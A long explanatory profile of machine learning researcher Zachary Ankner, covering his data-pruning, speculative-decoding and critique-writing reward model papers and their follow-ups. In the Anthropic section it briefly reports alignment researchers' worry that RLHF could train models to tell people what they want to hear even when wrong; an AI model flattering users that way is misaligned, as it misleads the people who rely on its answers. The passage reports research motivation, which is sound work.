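# Zachary Ankner: from efficient language model training to alignment research

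## Who is Zachary Ankner, and what does the public record show of his career?

Zachary Ankner, who also publishes as Zack Ankner, is a machine learning researcher who studies language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude. His published work has three stages. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the start-up MosaicML, he worked mainly on making language models more efficient to train and faster to run. In 2024, at Databricks, the data company that had bought MosaicML, he worked on choosing better training text and on models that grade a chatbot's answers. By June 2025 he was at Anthropic, which makes Claude, where he co-wrote a paper on a method for training a model on labels it produces itself. The stages overlap, since his last efficiency paper came out in February 2025, half a year after the paper on grading answers.

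Almost everything public about Zachary Ankner's career comes from the author order, affiliations and equal-contribution footnotes in his papers. The fullest list of his work is his author page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography. It has twelve distinct works from 2022 to 2025, and he is the first author of six.

### From raw text to assistant

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

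Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a large body of text, predicting each next token, and the training program keeps nudging the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. For a text with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, pretraining lowers the average of

$$-\log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training takes a lot of text, and Ankner and colleagues trained most of their larger models on 20 tokens for every parameter.

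The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may write three more questions in the same style. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and the usual recipe relies on people. Some of them write model answers for the system to imitate. Others compare answers, and each comparison yields a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. (The label can also come from a stronger model, a common substitute for paid annotators.)

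Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the answer a score, $r(x,y)$. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, set out the standard way to train one, which treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about which answer the judge preferred:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

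Here $y^+$ is the answer the judge chose, $y^-$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training raises the probability of the judge's choices across all the pairs. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

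In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores answers in place of human judges because there are far more than people could read. In an experiment reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) ran 250,000 rounds of this process for each of two assistants. A reward model can also help without further training the assistant. It scores several answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

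### MIT and MosaicML

Ankner's earliest papers date from 2022, and not all concern language models. *EntailSum*, a journal article with Purvaja Balaji, Amar Gupta and others, is about summarising a chosen aspect of a text. A December 2022 paper with Alex Renda, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Jonathan Frankle and Tian Jin is about whether simpler structure in the input data lets engineers remove more of a neural network. He was fourth of six authors on a method for generating 3D shapes, which appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. *Vid3D*, a June 2024 paper with Rishab Parthasarathy and Aaron Gokaslan, is about producing moving 3D scenes with a model made for ordinary video. Both 3D papers are listed under his name in dblp and on *Zack Ankner*, his profile on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face.

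Frankle was also chief scientist of MosaicML, which sold other firms the means to train language models on their own data. Naveen Rao and Hanlin Tang founded the company in 2021, according to *MosaicML Acquisition* (2023), a notice from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where Frankle was an affiliate. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department also counts Frankle and MIT professor Michael Carbin as co-founders. By its account, Rao wrote to them unexpectedly in 2020 after reading their paper on shrinking neural networks without losing performance. Ankner's December 2022 paper belongs to the same line of research.

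Frankle's team at MosaicML studied how neural networks learn in practice and changed the training procedure to cut its cost. In their first demonstration, according to MIT EECS, the founders trained an image classifier four times faster. The speed-up came from about 17 small changes combined. In 2023 the company released an open-source language model and a library of its training methods.

The first paper to tie Ankner to MosaicML, *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining*, appeared in May 2023. Ankner, Naomi Saphra, Davis Blalock, Frankle and Matthew Leavitt changed how many words they hid from a model over the course of its pretraining. The paper lists both MosaicML and MIT as affiliations, and the contact address is Ankner's at MIT. It is unclear when he began at MosaicML or in what role.

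His other collaborators in this period were at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). *Striped Attention* (Brandon, Nrusimha and colleagues, 2023) presented a better way to divide very long texts among several chips during training, and it lists Ankner under both CSAIL and MosaicML. *Hydra* (Ankner, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) followed three months later, with equal credit for Ankner and Parthasarathy. It used small add-on networks that guess several tokens ahead to generate text faster.

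William Brandon, Aniruddha Nrusimha and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley worked on both of these papers, and Ragan-Kelley also co-authored the February 2025 efficiency paper. Tian Jin collaborated with Ankner the longest, from the 2022 paper on shrinking networks, through *Striped Attention*, to the February 2025 paper. The Hugging Face profile also lists membership of MIT's Programming Systems Group, but does not show whether Ankner was a student or an employee.

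### The sale to Databricks

In late June 2023, Databricks announced that it would buy MosaicML for roughly $1.3 billion. Databricks stores and analyses data for large organisations, and MosaicML had the tools to train models on such data. In March 2024 the combined company released DBRX, an open-source language model built with the same tools it offered customers.

Much stayed the same for a researcher at MosaicML. Frankle went on to lead research at Databricks as its chief AI scientist. The software also carried over. For *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner and colleagues trained models from MosaicML's MPT family with the company's code and tested them on its set of benchmarks. *Hydra* still lists Ankner at MosaicML in February 2024, more than seven months after the announcement, and Databricks first appears beside his name that May.

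After MosaicML was sold, the subjects of Ankner's papers shifted from how models are trained and run towards the data they learn from. There is little evidence that the new owner caused this. Choosing training data well also saves computation, which had always been MosaicML's business, and Ankner's duties before and after the sale are unknown.

Three papers from 2024 list Ankner under both Databricks and MIT. *Perplexed by Perplexity*, from May, is about using a small model to pick the training text for a larger one. He wrote it with Cody Blakeney, Kartik Sreenivasan, Max Marion, Leavitt (by then at DatologyAI) and Mansheej Paul. A paper from August covers Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Ankner and Paul contributed equally to it, and their co-authors were Brandon Cui, Jonathan Chang and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who was at both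 Databricks and the University of California, San Diego. Both papers give an MIT address for Ankner, so he had evidently not left the university for the company.

The third paper, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), had more authors. It studied what happens to a model when computers handle its numbers with fewer bits, which takes less computing power but is less exact. Tanishq Kumar and Ankner were equal first authors. Paul is the only person who co-wrote all three of Ankner's Databricks papers with him.

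*Learning to Keep a Promise* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, February 2025) lists "Zack Ankner" under CSAIL alone, with no mention of Databricks. The paper describes training a model to mark parts of its answer that can be generated at the same time. Ankner may have left Databricks by then, but it is equally possible that this was an MIT project in which Databricks had no part, since affiliations often reflect the project rather than the employer.

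### Anthropic

Four months later Ankner was the second author, after Jiaxin Wen, of the paper that introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search for labels that a base model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The paper lists both men under Anthropic. The work belongs to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Wen, Ankner and colleagues explain why they did this work in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They worry that once models can do things that people cannot reliably check, RLHF might train them to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong.

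The move brought new collaborators, and none of Ankner's co-authors on the paper had appeared on any of the eleven earlier works. They included Samuel Marks, Collin Burns, Ethan Perez and Jan Leike at Anthropic, and others from New York University, George Washington University and the funder Schmidt Sciences.

The papers suggest he joined Anthropic around the first half of 2025, but this is a rough estimate because research usually starts months before it appears. His job title there is unknown. Neither the paper nor the post links him to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship, whereas Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) identify fellows in a later post on the same blog.

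His position in late 2026 is also unconfirmed. The latest evidence is a January 2026 revision of the ICM paper, which still lists him at Anthropic, though authors often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work. As of December 2025, dblp listed nothing by him after June 2025. His Hugging Face profile lists Databricks and the MIT group but not Anthropic, and gives no job title. He published from MIT for years, but neither the profile nor the papers mention a degree, so it is unclear what he studied there or whether he graduated.

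## How did he try to make language models cheaper to train and run?

Training a language model costs money, and so does every answer it produces. Ankner worked on reducing both costs. His main paper on the subject, *Perplexed by Perplexity*, is about using a small model to choose a large model's training text. He and his colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

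### Choosing text by perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}.$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A text that the model predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

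Ankner and colleagues used this measure for data pruning, which means training on a selected part of a dataset instead of all of it:

1. Split the dataset at random into two parts.
2. Train a small "reference model" on the first part. Theirs always had 125 million parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens.
3. Compute the reference model's perplexity on every text in the second part.
4. Rank those texts by perplexity and keep the low, medium or high range. To keep half the texts, "medium" means everything from the 25th to the 75th percentile.
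5. Train the large model from scratch on the texts that remain.

The split stops the reference model from scoring text it has already trained on, because that text would look easier than it is. Designers of older perplexity filters built a simple statistical model from clean, curated text and threw out whatever looked unlike that text. Ankner's reference model instead learns from the same mixture it scores, so a high perplexity is closer to a sign that a text is difficult.

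The large models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. The team trained them on two public datasets, the Pile and Dolma, ran each experiment twice and tested the results on 33 question-answering tasks. They adjusted every task score for guessing. If guessing gets a fraction $a_r$ of the answers right and the model gets $a_m$ right, the model's score is

$$\frac{a_m - a_r}{1 - a_r}.$$

On a four-choice test, for example, a model with 40% correct answers scores 20 out of 100. Pruning raised the average score in all four comparisons:

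| Large model and dataset | Range kept (half the texts) | Score without pruning | Score with pruning | Reduction in steps to match the unpruned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, Pile | High | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.31 times |
| 3 billion, Pile | High | 18.63 | 20.67 | 1.45 times |
| 1 billion, Dolma | Medium | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.29 times |
| 3 billion, Dolma | Medium | 19.2 | 19.79 | 1.14 times |

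On the Pile, the gain was slightly larger for the bigger model, but on Dolma it fell from 1.51 points for the smaller model to 0.59 for the bigger one. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the gain would disappear for a model of commercial size. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Ankner and colleagues had reported smaller best results, a gain of 1.35 points and 1.36 times fewer steps.

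The step counts leave out the compute used by the reference model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and scoring takes two. By that estimate, training the reference model and scoring the text added less than 5% to the compute for a 3-billion-parameter run, while pruning cut the steps by 31% on the Pile and 12% on Dolma. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the extra compute was roughly a fifth of the run, which is most of what pruning saved. The method is therefore worthwhile when the final model is much larger than the reference model, or when developers reuse the scores for several models.

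### Why the best range differed

Keeping the wrong range could make a model worse than no pruning. With 1-billion-parameter models, keeping the low-perplexity half of the Pile cut the average score from 13.73 to 9.56, and keeping the low half of Dolma also lowered the score. The medium range was best for Dolma but slightly lowered the score on the Pile. How much text the team kept mattered less. With the right range for a dataset, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the texts always beat no pruning.

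Ankner and colleagues had no theory to predict the best range for a new dataset, but the contents of these two suggest an explanation. The Pile combines 22 sources, and about 16% of it comes from general web scrapes. Much of the rest is specialised, such as code, legal text and scientific papers. Keeping the high-perplexity half cut the shares of GitHub code and of ArXiv and PubMed Central papers to a third or less, and nearly doubled the shares of two web collections. This probably helped because most of the 33 tasks test general knowledge, everyday reasoning and ordinary language.

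Dolma is already about 81% web pages, so a shift toward web pages would improve it less. In a large web scrape, some of the highest-perplexity pages are likely to be garbled and some of the lowest are likely to be repetitive boilerplate, so keeping only the medium-perplexity pages removes both.

Pruning also made the models worse at predicting text from the original dataset. For the 1-billion-parameter models, perplexity on held-out text rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma, even though task scores improved. The held-out text had the original mixture of sources, including kinds of text that pruning had mostly removed from the training data. The tasks depended more on the kinds that pruning had kept.

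Test perplexity can mislead for other reasons too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model predicts one long enough text accurately and confidently, there must be another text with very low perplexity that the model still gets wrong.

The choice of evaluation measure helps explain why Ankner's conclusion differed from that of the study he built on. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity worked better than two more complicated ways of ranking training text. They used only pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and judged their models mainly by test perplexity. Their best results came from keeping text with mid-range perplexity, as scored by a reference model with 52 billion parameters. Test perplexity was 2.2% better than the best result with a 124-million-parameter reference model,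 so good selection seemed to need a large model.

Max Marion then joined Ankner's team, which measured task scores and found that a small reference model was enough for pruning to improve them. The team did not try a larger reference model, which may still choose better text, as Marion and colleagues found.

### Where the gains shrank

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a big one. When Ankner and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on five times the usual amount of text, the gain from pruning fell only slightly on the Pile, from 1.89 points to 1.74, but on Dolma it fell from 1.51 to 0.84.

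Pruning also leaves less text to train on. A developer who discards half of a dataset has to repeat the other half twice as often to fill the same training run. The advantage of pruning lasted for runs of up to two passes through the original dataset, or four through the pruned one, and faded in longer runs.

Scores on symbolic problem solving, which covers tasks such as arithmetic word problems and simple algorithms, fell in all four main comparisons. The largest drop was from 4.88 to 2.91, for the 3-billion-parameter model on the Pile. Such scores are close to what guessing would produce, and the drops at 1 billion parameters were under 0.2 points. Two other runs on the Pile, which kept 25% and 75% of the texts, scored slightly above the unpruned model. The drops at 3 billion parameters are harder to dismiss as chance, and would be expected after removing so much code and scientific writing.

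### Later tests of perplexity as a filter

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports using perplexity to filter web text, but filters that are more complex or need less compute have beaten it. The closest follow-up, *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reused most of Ankner's settings on a small sample of Dolma. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5.78 on 20 benchmarks when trained on unfiltered text and 8.22 when trained on text in the middle range of perplexity.

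A much simpler filter reached 9.20. It looks up how common each token is in the whole dataset, then drops texts where the average or spread of those frequencies is unusual. Normal prose mixes common words such as "the" with rarer ones such as "president" in fairly steady proportions, but lists of keywords and strings of symbols don't. The frequency filter took 15 minutes, while training a reference model and scoring the text with it took 216 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

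Seo and colleagues also found a much larger loss on symbolic problems, from 13.22 without filtering to 7.91 with the perplexity filter. But when they applied the same filter to a dataset made up mostly of code, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's symbolic average rose from 9.51 to 11.21. The damage therefore seems to come from removing code from a mixed dataset, more than from choosing the wrong code. (A model a tenth of the size got slightly worse, so the evidence is thin.)

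Selecting text by perplexity worked less well on data that other filters had already cleaned. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) selected training text from ClimbMix, a heavily filtered web dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They kept text in the middle range of perplexity, as Ankner had advised for filtered data. At four of five model sizes, the resulting models scored lower than models trained on randomly selected text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model trained on the middle range scored 0.2535 and the one trained on random text scored 0.2609, where 1 is a perfect score.

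This was a harsh test, since they kept only 2.6% of the documents and Ankner had never kept less than 25%. Two other established selection methods also scored lower than random selection at the largest size. The best score at that size, 0.2727, came from a recipe that an AI agent had found by trial and error. The recipe picked half the documents at random and ranked candidates for the other half by several features, including perplexity. Unlike Ankner's filter for the Pile, it favoured fairly low perplexity.

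In *DataMan* (2025), a model trained on the lowest-perplexity text had a test perplexity of 16.04, against 11.34 for one trained on the highest-perplexity text. This agrees with Ankner's finding that the easiest text is the worst choice. Random selection did better than both, at 10.75, though Ankner's results give reason to distrust test perplexity as a measure. Perplexity filters are now also used in post-training. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, cites Ankner's paper for dropping the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest.

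A more basic challenge is that any filtering may stop helping once developers have enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of Common Crawl and trained models on either the whole sample or one of five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when they made enough passes through the data.

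Mohri and colleagues' result is consistent with the way Ankner's gain on Dolma shrank with longer training, although they did not test a perplexity filter. Their result may not matter in practice for a long time. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimated that no filtering might become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times the computation that one of Ankner's 3-billion-parameter models needed.

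### Faster training by other means

Two of Ankner's earlier papers changed the training process rather than the choice of text. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* concerns BERT, an older kind of language model that analyses text instead of writing it. Developers pretrain BERT by hiding some of the tokens in a text, usually a fixed 15%, and having the model fill them in. Ankner and his co-authors started at 30% and lowered the rate steadily to 15%.

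Hiding more tokens gives the model more predictions to learn from in each text, while hiding fewer leaves it more context. The falling rate combined these benefits. With it, the smaller version of BERT averaged 84.29 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, compared with 83.83 for a fixed 15% and 84.12 for a fixed 30%. It also matched the 15% version's best score in 1.89 times fewer steps. Raising the rate from 15% to 30% during training did not help, so the order mattered. The gain over the better fixed rate was small, and the method has no direct use for chatbots, because their pretraining has no masking rate to adjust.

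*Striped Attention* (November 2023) is about training language models on very long texts. These models use a step called attention, in which each token draws on information from the tokens before it. Long texts need too much memory for one chip, so an earlier method, Ring Attention, split the text into consecutive blocks and gave one to each chip. The chips then passed information about their blocks around in a ring.

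Brandon and colleagues, with Ankner as fourth of seven authors, noticed that this divided the work unevenly. Each token is compared only with earlier ones, so the chip with the start of the text had little to do in most rounds, while the chip with the end had a full load. Each round lasted until the busiest chip finished. They instead assigned tokens to the chips in rotation. With four chips, the first gets tokens 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the second gets tokens 1, 5, 9 and so on. Every chip can then skip about half of its comparisons in each round.

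The calculation gives the same result and in theory can run almost twice as fast. In their tests, training ran up to 1.45 times faster on eight GPUs with texts of about 260,000 tokens, and 1.65 times faster on 16 of Google's TPU chips with texts of 786,000 tokens.

### Faster answers

A chatbot normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches all of the model's parameters from memory. The fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's computing power goes unused. In speculative decoding, a small add-on guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model uses the spare computing power to check all the guesses in one pass. It keeps those that match its own predictions.

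In an existing system called Medusa, the add-on was a set of small networks, one for each future position, that had no access to each other's predictions. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so the predictions often didn't fit together. In *Hydra* (2024), Ankner and colleagues gave each network the tokens predicted for the positions before its own. That change alone made generation up to 1.1 times faster than Medusa. With larger networks and better training, their system was up to 1.31 times faster than Medusa and 2.7 times faster than ordinary generation. They measured this on chat models with 7 billion to 33 billion parameters. In the main tests, the system kept only predictions that matched the large model's most likely token, so the text was identical to what the large model would have generated by itself.

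In *Learning to Keep a Promise* (2025), Jin and colleagues, with Ankner as third of nine authors, trained a model to mark parts of an answer that do not depend on each other, such as the separate items in a list of tips, so that they can be generated at the same time. At each mark, the model writes the topic and rough length of the missing part and moves on, while a second process fills it in. Earlier systems found such parts with fixed rules about lists and paragraphs, which could fail over a missing punctuation mark.

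The training had two stages. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added marks to about 87,000 existing answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. In the second, this model wrote ten versions of each answer, and the team scored every version for speed and quality. They used the best and worst versions as a preference pair for further training.

The team produced a range of models by varying the weight given to quality, then tested them on 805 prompts. The slowest model ran at 1.21 times the speed of ordinary generation, and its quality, judged by comparing answers, was 2.2% higher. The fastest ran at 1.93 times the speed, but its quality was 7.1% lower.

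## How do his critique-writing reward models work?

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without generating any text. Developers build one by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a reward head, a small network that outputs a single number. The model processes the prompt and answer only once before giving a score, so it has to detect any mistake, such as a slip in the third line of a proof, in that one pass. With only a reward head, it has lost a chatbot's ability to work through a hard problem in words, using each sentence as input for the next.

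In August 2024, Ankner and colleagues proposed Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) reward models, which keep both the language layer and the reward head. A CLoud model first writes a critique of the answer, which is a few hundred words long in the published examples. It then produces a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

Developers were already asking chatbots to reason about an answer and then grade it, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. But these judges generally picked the better answer less often than ordinary reward models did. CLoud combines the judge's written reasoning with the reward model's training on preference pairs.

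### The loss

The standard formula for turning the gap between two scores into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-).$$

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, its probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the rejected answer leads by a point, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the model most strongly on the pairs that it gets wrong. CLoud uses the same loss, except that each score also depends on a critique $c$ of that answer:

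$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big).$$

### Training on its own critiques

The prompts came from two public datasets that cover general chat, reasoning and following instructions. For each prompt, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers. A much larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, picked the better answer and wrote a critique of each. Ankner and colleagues told the larger model to consider whether each answer was helpful, relevant and concise, and not to give a numerical score.

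They then trained CLoud models from two base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to imitate the 405B model's critiques.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer, and replace the 405B model's critiques with these.
3. Add a reward head and train it on the preference pairs, with the model's own critiques as input, while continuing to train the model to write critiques.

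The last step minimises a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{critique}},$$

where $L_{\text{critique}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the critiques and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The team tried weights of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Without the second term, the model could lose its ability to write critiques and overfit to the scores.

Replacing the critiques matters because the reward model runs without the 405B model once it is in use. The reward head then has only the smaller model's critiques, which are likely to miss more errors and contain more false complaints, so it needs to learn how much to rely on them.

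The team tested this step on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When they trained the reward head on the 405B model's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. This left the 8B model about a point less accurate than an ordinary reward model, which writes no critiques.

### Better at ranking, slightly better at choosing

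With all three steps, CLoud models beat ordinary reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. Ankner and colleagues trained both kinds on the same preference pairs and searched for good training settings for each. CLoud did better in all four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. On chat and safety, the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B ordinary one. CLoud was still weak on hard chat, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 70B CLoud model was right about 58% of the time, and the 8B model less than half the time.

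To test whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers, the team used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They used ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts meant to resemble demanding real requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt, and the 405B model compared the chosen answer with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

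With 16 answers to choose from, CLoud raised the win rate by only 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. One likely reason is that all the answers came from the same small chatbot, which limited how good even a perfect choice could be. The team used best-of-N as a stand-in for RLHF and did not train an assistant on CLoud's scores.

Because a CLoud model can write a different critique each time, it can also score an answer several times and average the results:

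$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y, c_i).$$

Averaging over as many as 16 critiques helped only on RewardBench's reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. For the 8B model, accuracy improved consistently only on solutions of one or two sentences, and it got worse on longer ones with more than eight critiques. Averaging made no difference on ArenaHard.

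Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of CLoud at the AI company DeepSeek. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, they suggested that averaging its scores made little difference because the scores hardly changed from one attempt to the next, even though the critiques varied a lot.

The model can rank two solutions correctly even when its critique is wrong. In one of Ankner and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but the rejected solution contains a sign error and ends at −1. The 8B model's critique missed the error and described −1 as the only valid solution. The model still gave that solution the lower score, −0.0149 against 0.0027 for the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the correct solution only a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

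### Whose preferences did it learn?

The same 405B model chose the preferred answers, wrote the critiques and judged ArenaHard. The ArenaHard result therefore shows that CLoud was better at finding answers that this model prefers, and people might prefer others. The test may also have favoured CLoud, because both kinds of reward model learned from the 405B model's choices but only CLoud also learned from its critiques.

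CLoud's gains on RewardBench partly answer this objection, because they show that critiques improved accuracy on labels that did not come from the 405B model. RewardBench came out in March 2024, four months before that model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* that the 405B model matches 84.1% of the benchmark's labels.

But many of RewardBench's labels are based on whether a solution is correct or a reply is safe, not on which response people like more. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also notes that the benchmark has known biases.

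In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Ankner and colleagues added that a critique could weigh several people's preferences, whereas ordinary reward models predict an average. They supported this with the same RewardBench and ArenaHard gains, which do not test the idea because every training label came from one model.

Two teams provided better evidence by retraining CLoud on other data, though both were promoting their own methods. Yu and colleagues, at Meta, started from a 70B chat model and used preference pairs labeled mostly by humans. Liu and colleagues started from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

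| Team | Benchmark | Ordinary reward model | CLoud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | RewardBench | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | CrossEval | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | QA Feedback | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | SHP | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | RewardBench | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | PPE Preference | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 62.4 |
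| Liu and colleagues | RMB | 57.9 | 63.4 |

The gains on RewardBench were much smaller than the original 4.65 and 5.84 points. In Yu and colleagues' test, nearly all the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8 to 89.0. CLoud showed no clear benefit on the benchmarks that record human choices. It did slightly worse on SHP (Reddit votes) and PPE Preference (chatbot users' votes), and slightly better on QA Feedback (annotators' choices).

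In their version, Liu and colleagues put the reward head on a separate model from the one that wrote the critiques, whereas Ankner's team trained one model for both tasks. This difference may have made Liu and colleagues' version somewhat less accurate. Yu and colleagues also gained more from averaging. With 32 critiques, their CLoud model's RewardBench score rose from 87.6 to 88.5, with gains in both reasoning and safety.

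### Making the critiques better

CLoud's closest predecessor, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), appeared three months earlier. Its reward models took critiques written by other language models as input, so a second model had to critique every new answer. CLoud removed that need, but its training critiques still came from a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model would not have.

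Yu and colleagues addressed this with Critic-RM, in which a model learns from its own best critiques. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep only the preference pairs whose average grades agree with the human label, and the model then ranks or summarises the remaining critiques. Critic-RM scored 89.6 or 90.5 on RewardBench, depending on whether the critiques were ranked or summarised, compared with 87.6 for CLoud.

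A critique that sounds sensible may still do little to help the reward head. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, criticised CLoud and Critic-RM for training on fixed sets of critiques, which become out of date as the model changes. Their LatentRM keeps writing new ones during training and rewards each critique $z$ by how much probability the reward head, after reading it, gives to the correct ranking $y$:

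$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log P(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

Lee and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of several answers matched the correct ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order. An ordinary reward model averaged 0.673, and a model that reasoned and then wrote its scores as text averaged 0.588. A model with both written reasoning and a reward head averaged 0.706, and LatentRM averaged 0.712. This supports CLoud's choice to keep a reward head, though the ordinary model was the best on safety questions.

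Training on verdicts alone can also reward bad critiques, because a model that chooses between two answers will often be right by luck. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 human critiques to train a checker that lists the points a good critique should cover. A critique earned extra reward for covering those points correctly, but only if its verdict was right. With this extra reward, 17% of one model's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without it. An assistant trained with the resulting reward model also outperformed assistants trained with the alternatives on all three tests of their answers.

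### Where reasoning reward models stand

Reward models that reason in words now score well above the original CLoud models on RewardBench, where the 70B CLoud model averaged about 83. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, a 4B model scored 85.9 when it graded answers directly and 90.5 when it reasoned first. A 32B model from *RM-R1* (2025), which treats grading as a reasoning task, scored 91.4. Ordinary reward models, which only output a score, have improved too. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) notes that they still made up most of the top performers on RewardBench, although models that generate text did better on mathematical reasoning in its own tests of long answers.

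It is less clear that reasoning makes a reward model better for training an assistant. *RRC* (2026) reports that models that write out their judgments ranked answers much better than ordinary reward models but brought only marginal gains in reinforcement learning. These models had no reward head, so the researchers used the probability of the verdict token as the score. After reasoning, the model often gives its verdict a probability close to 1, so the score no longer shows how much better one answer is. CLoud's separate reward head avoids this particular problem.

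*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a sharper contrast in creative writing. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writing model. With a 4B judge and a 4B writing model, the writing model's rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge.

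Those ratings came from a 32B model trained on Reddit votes, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

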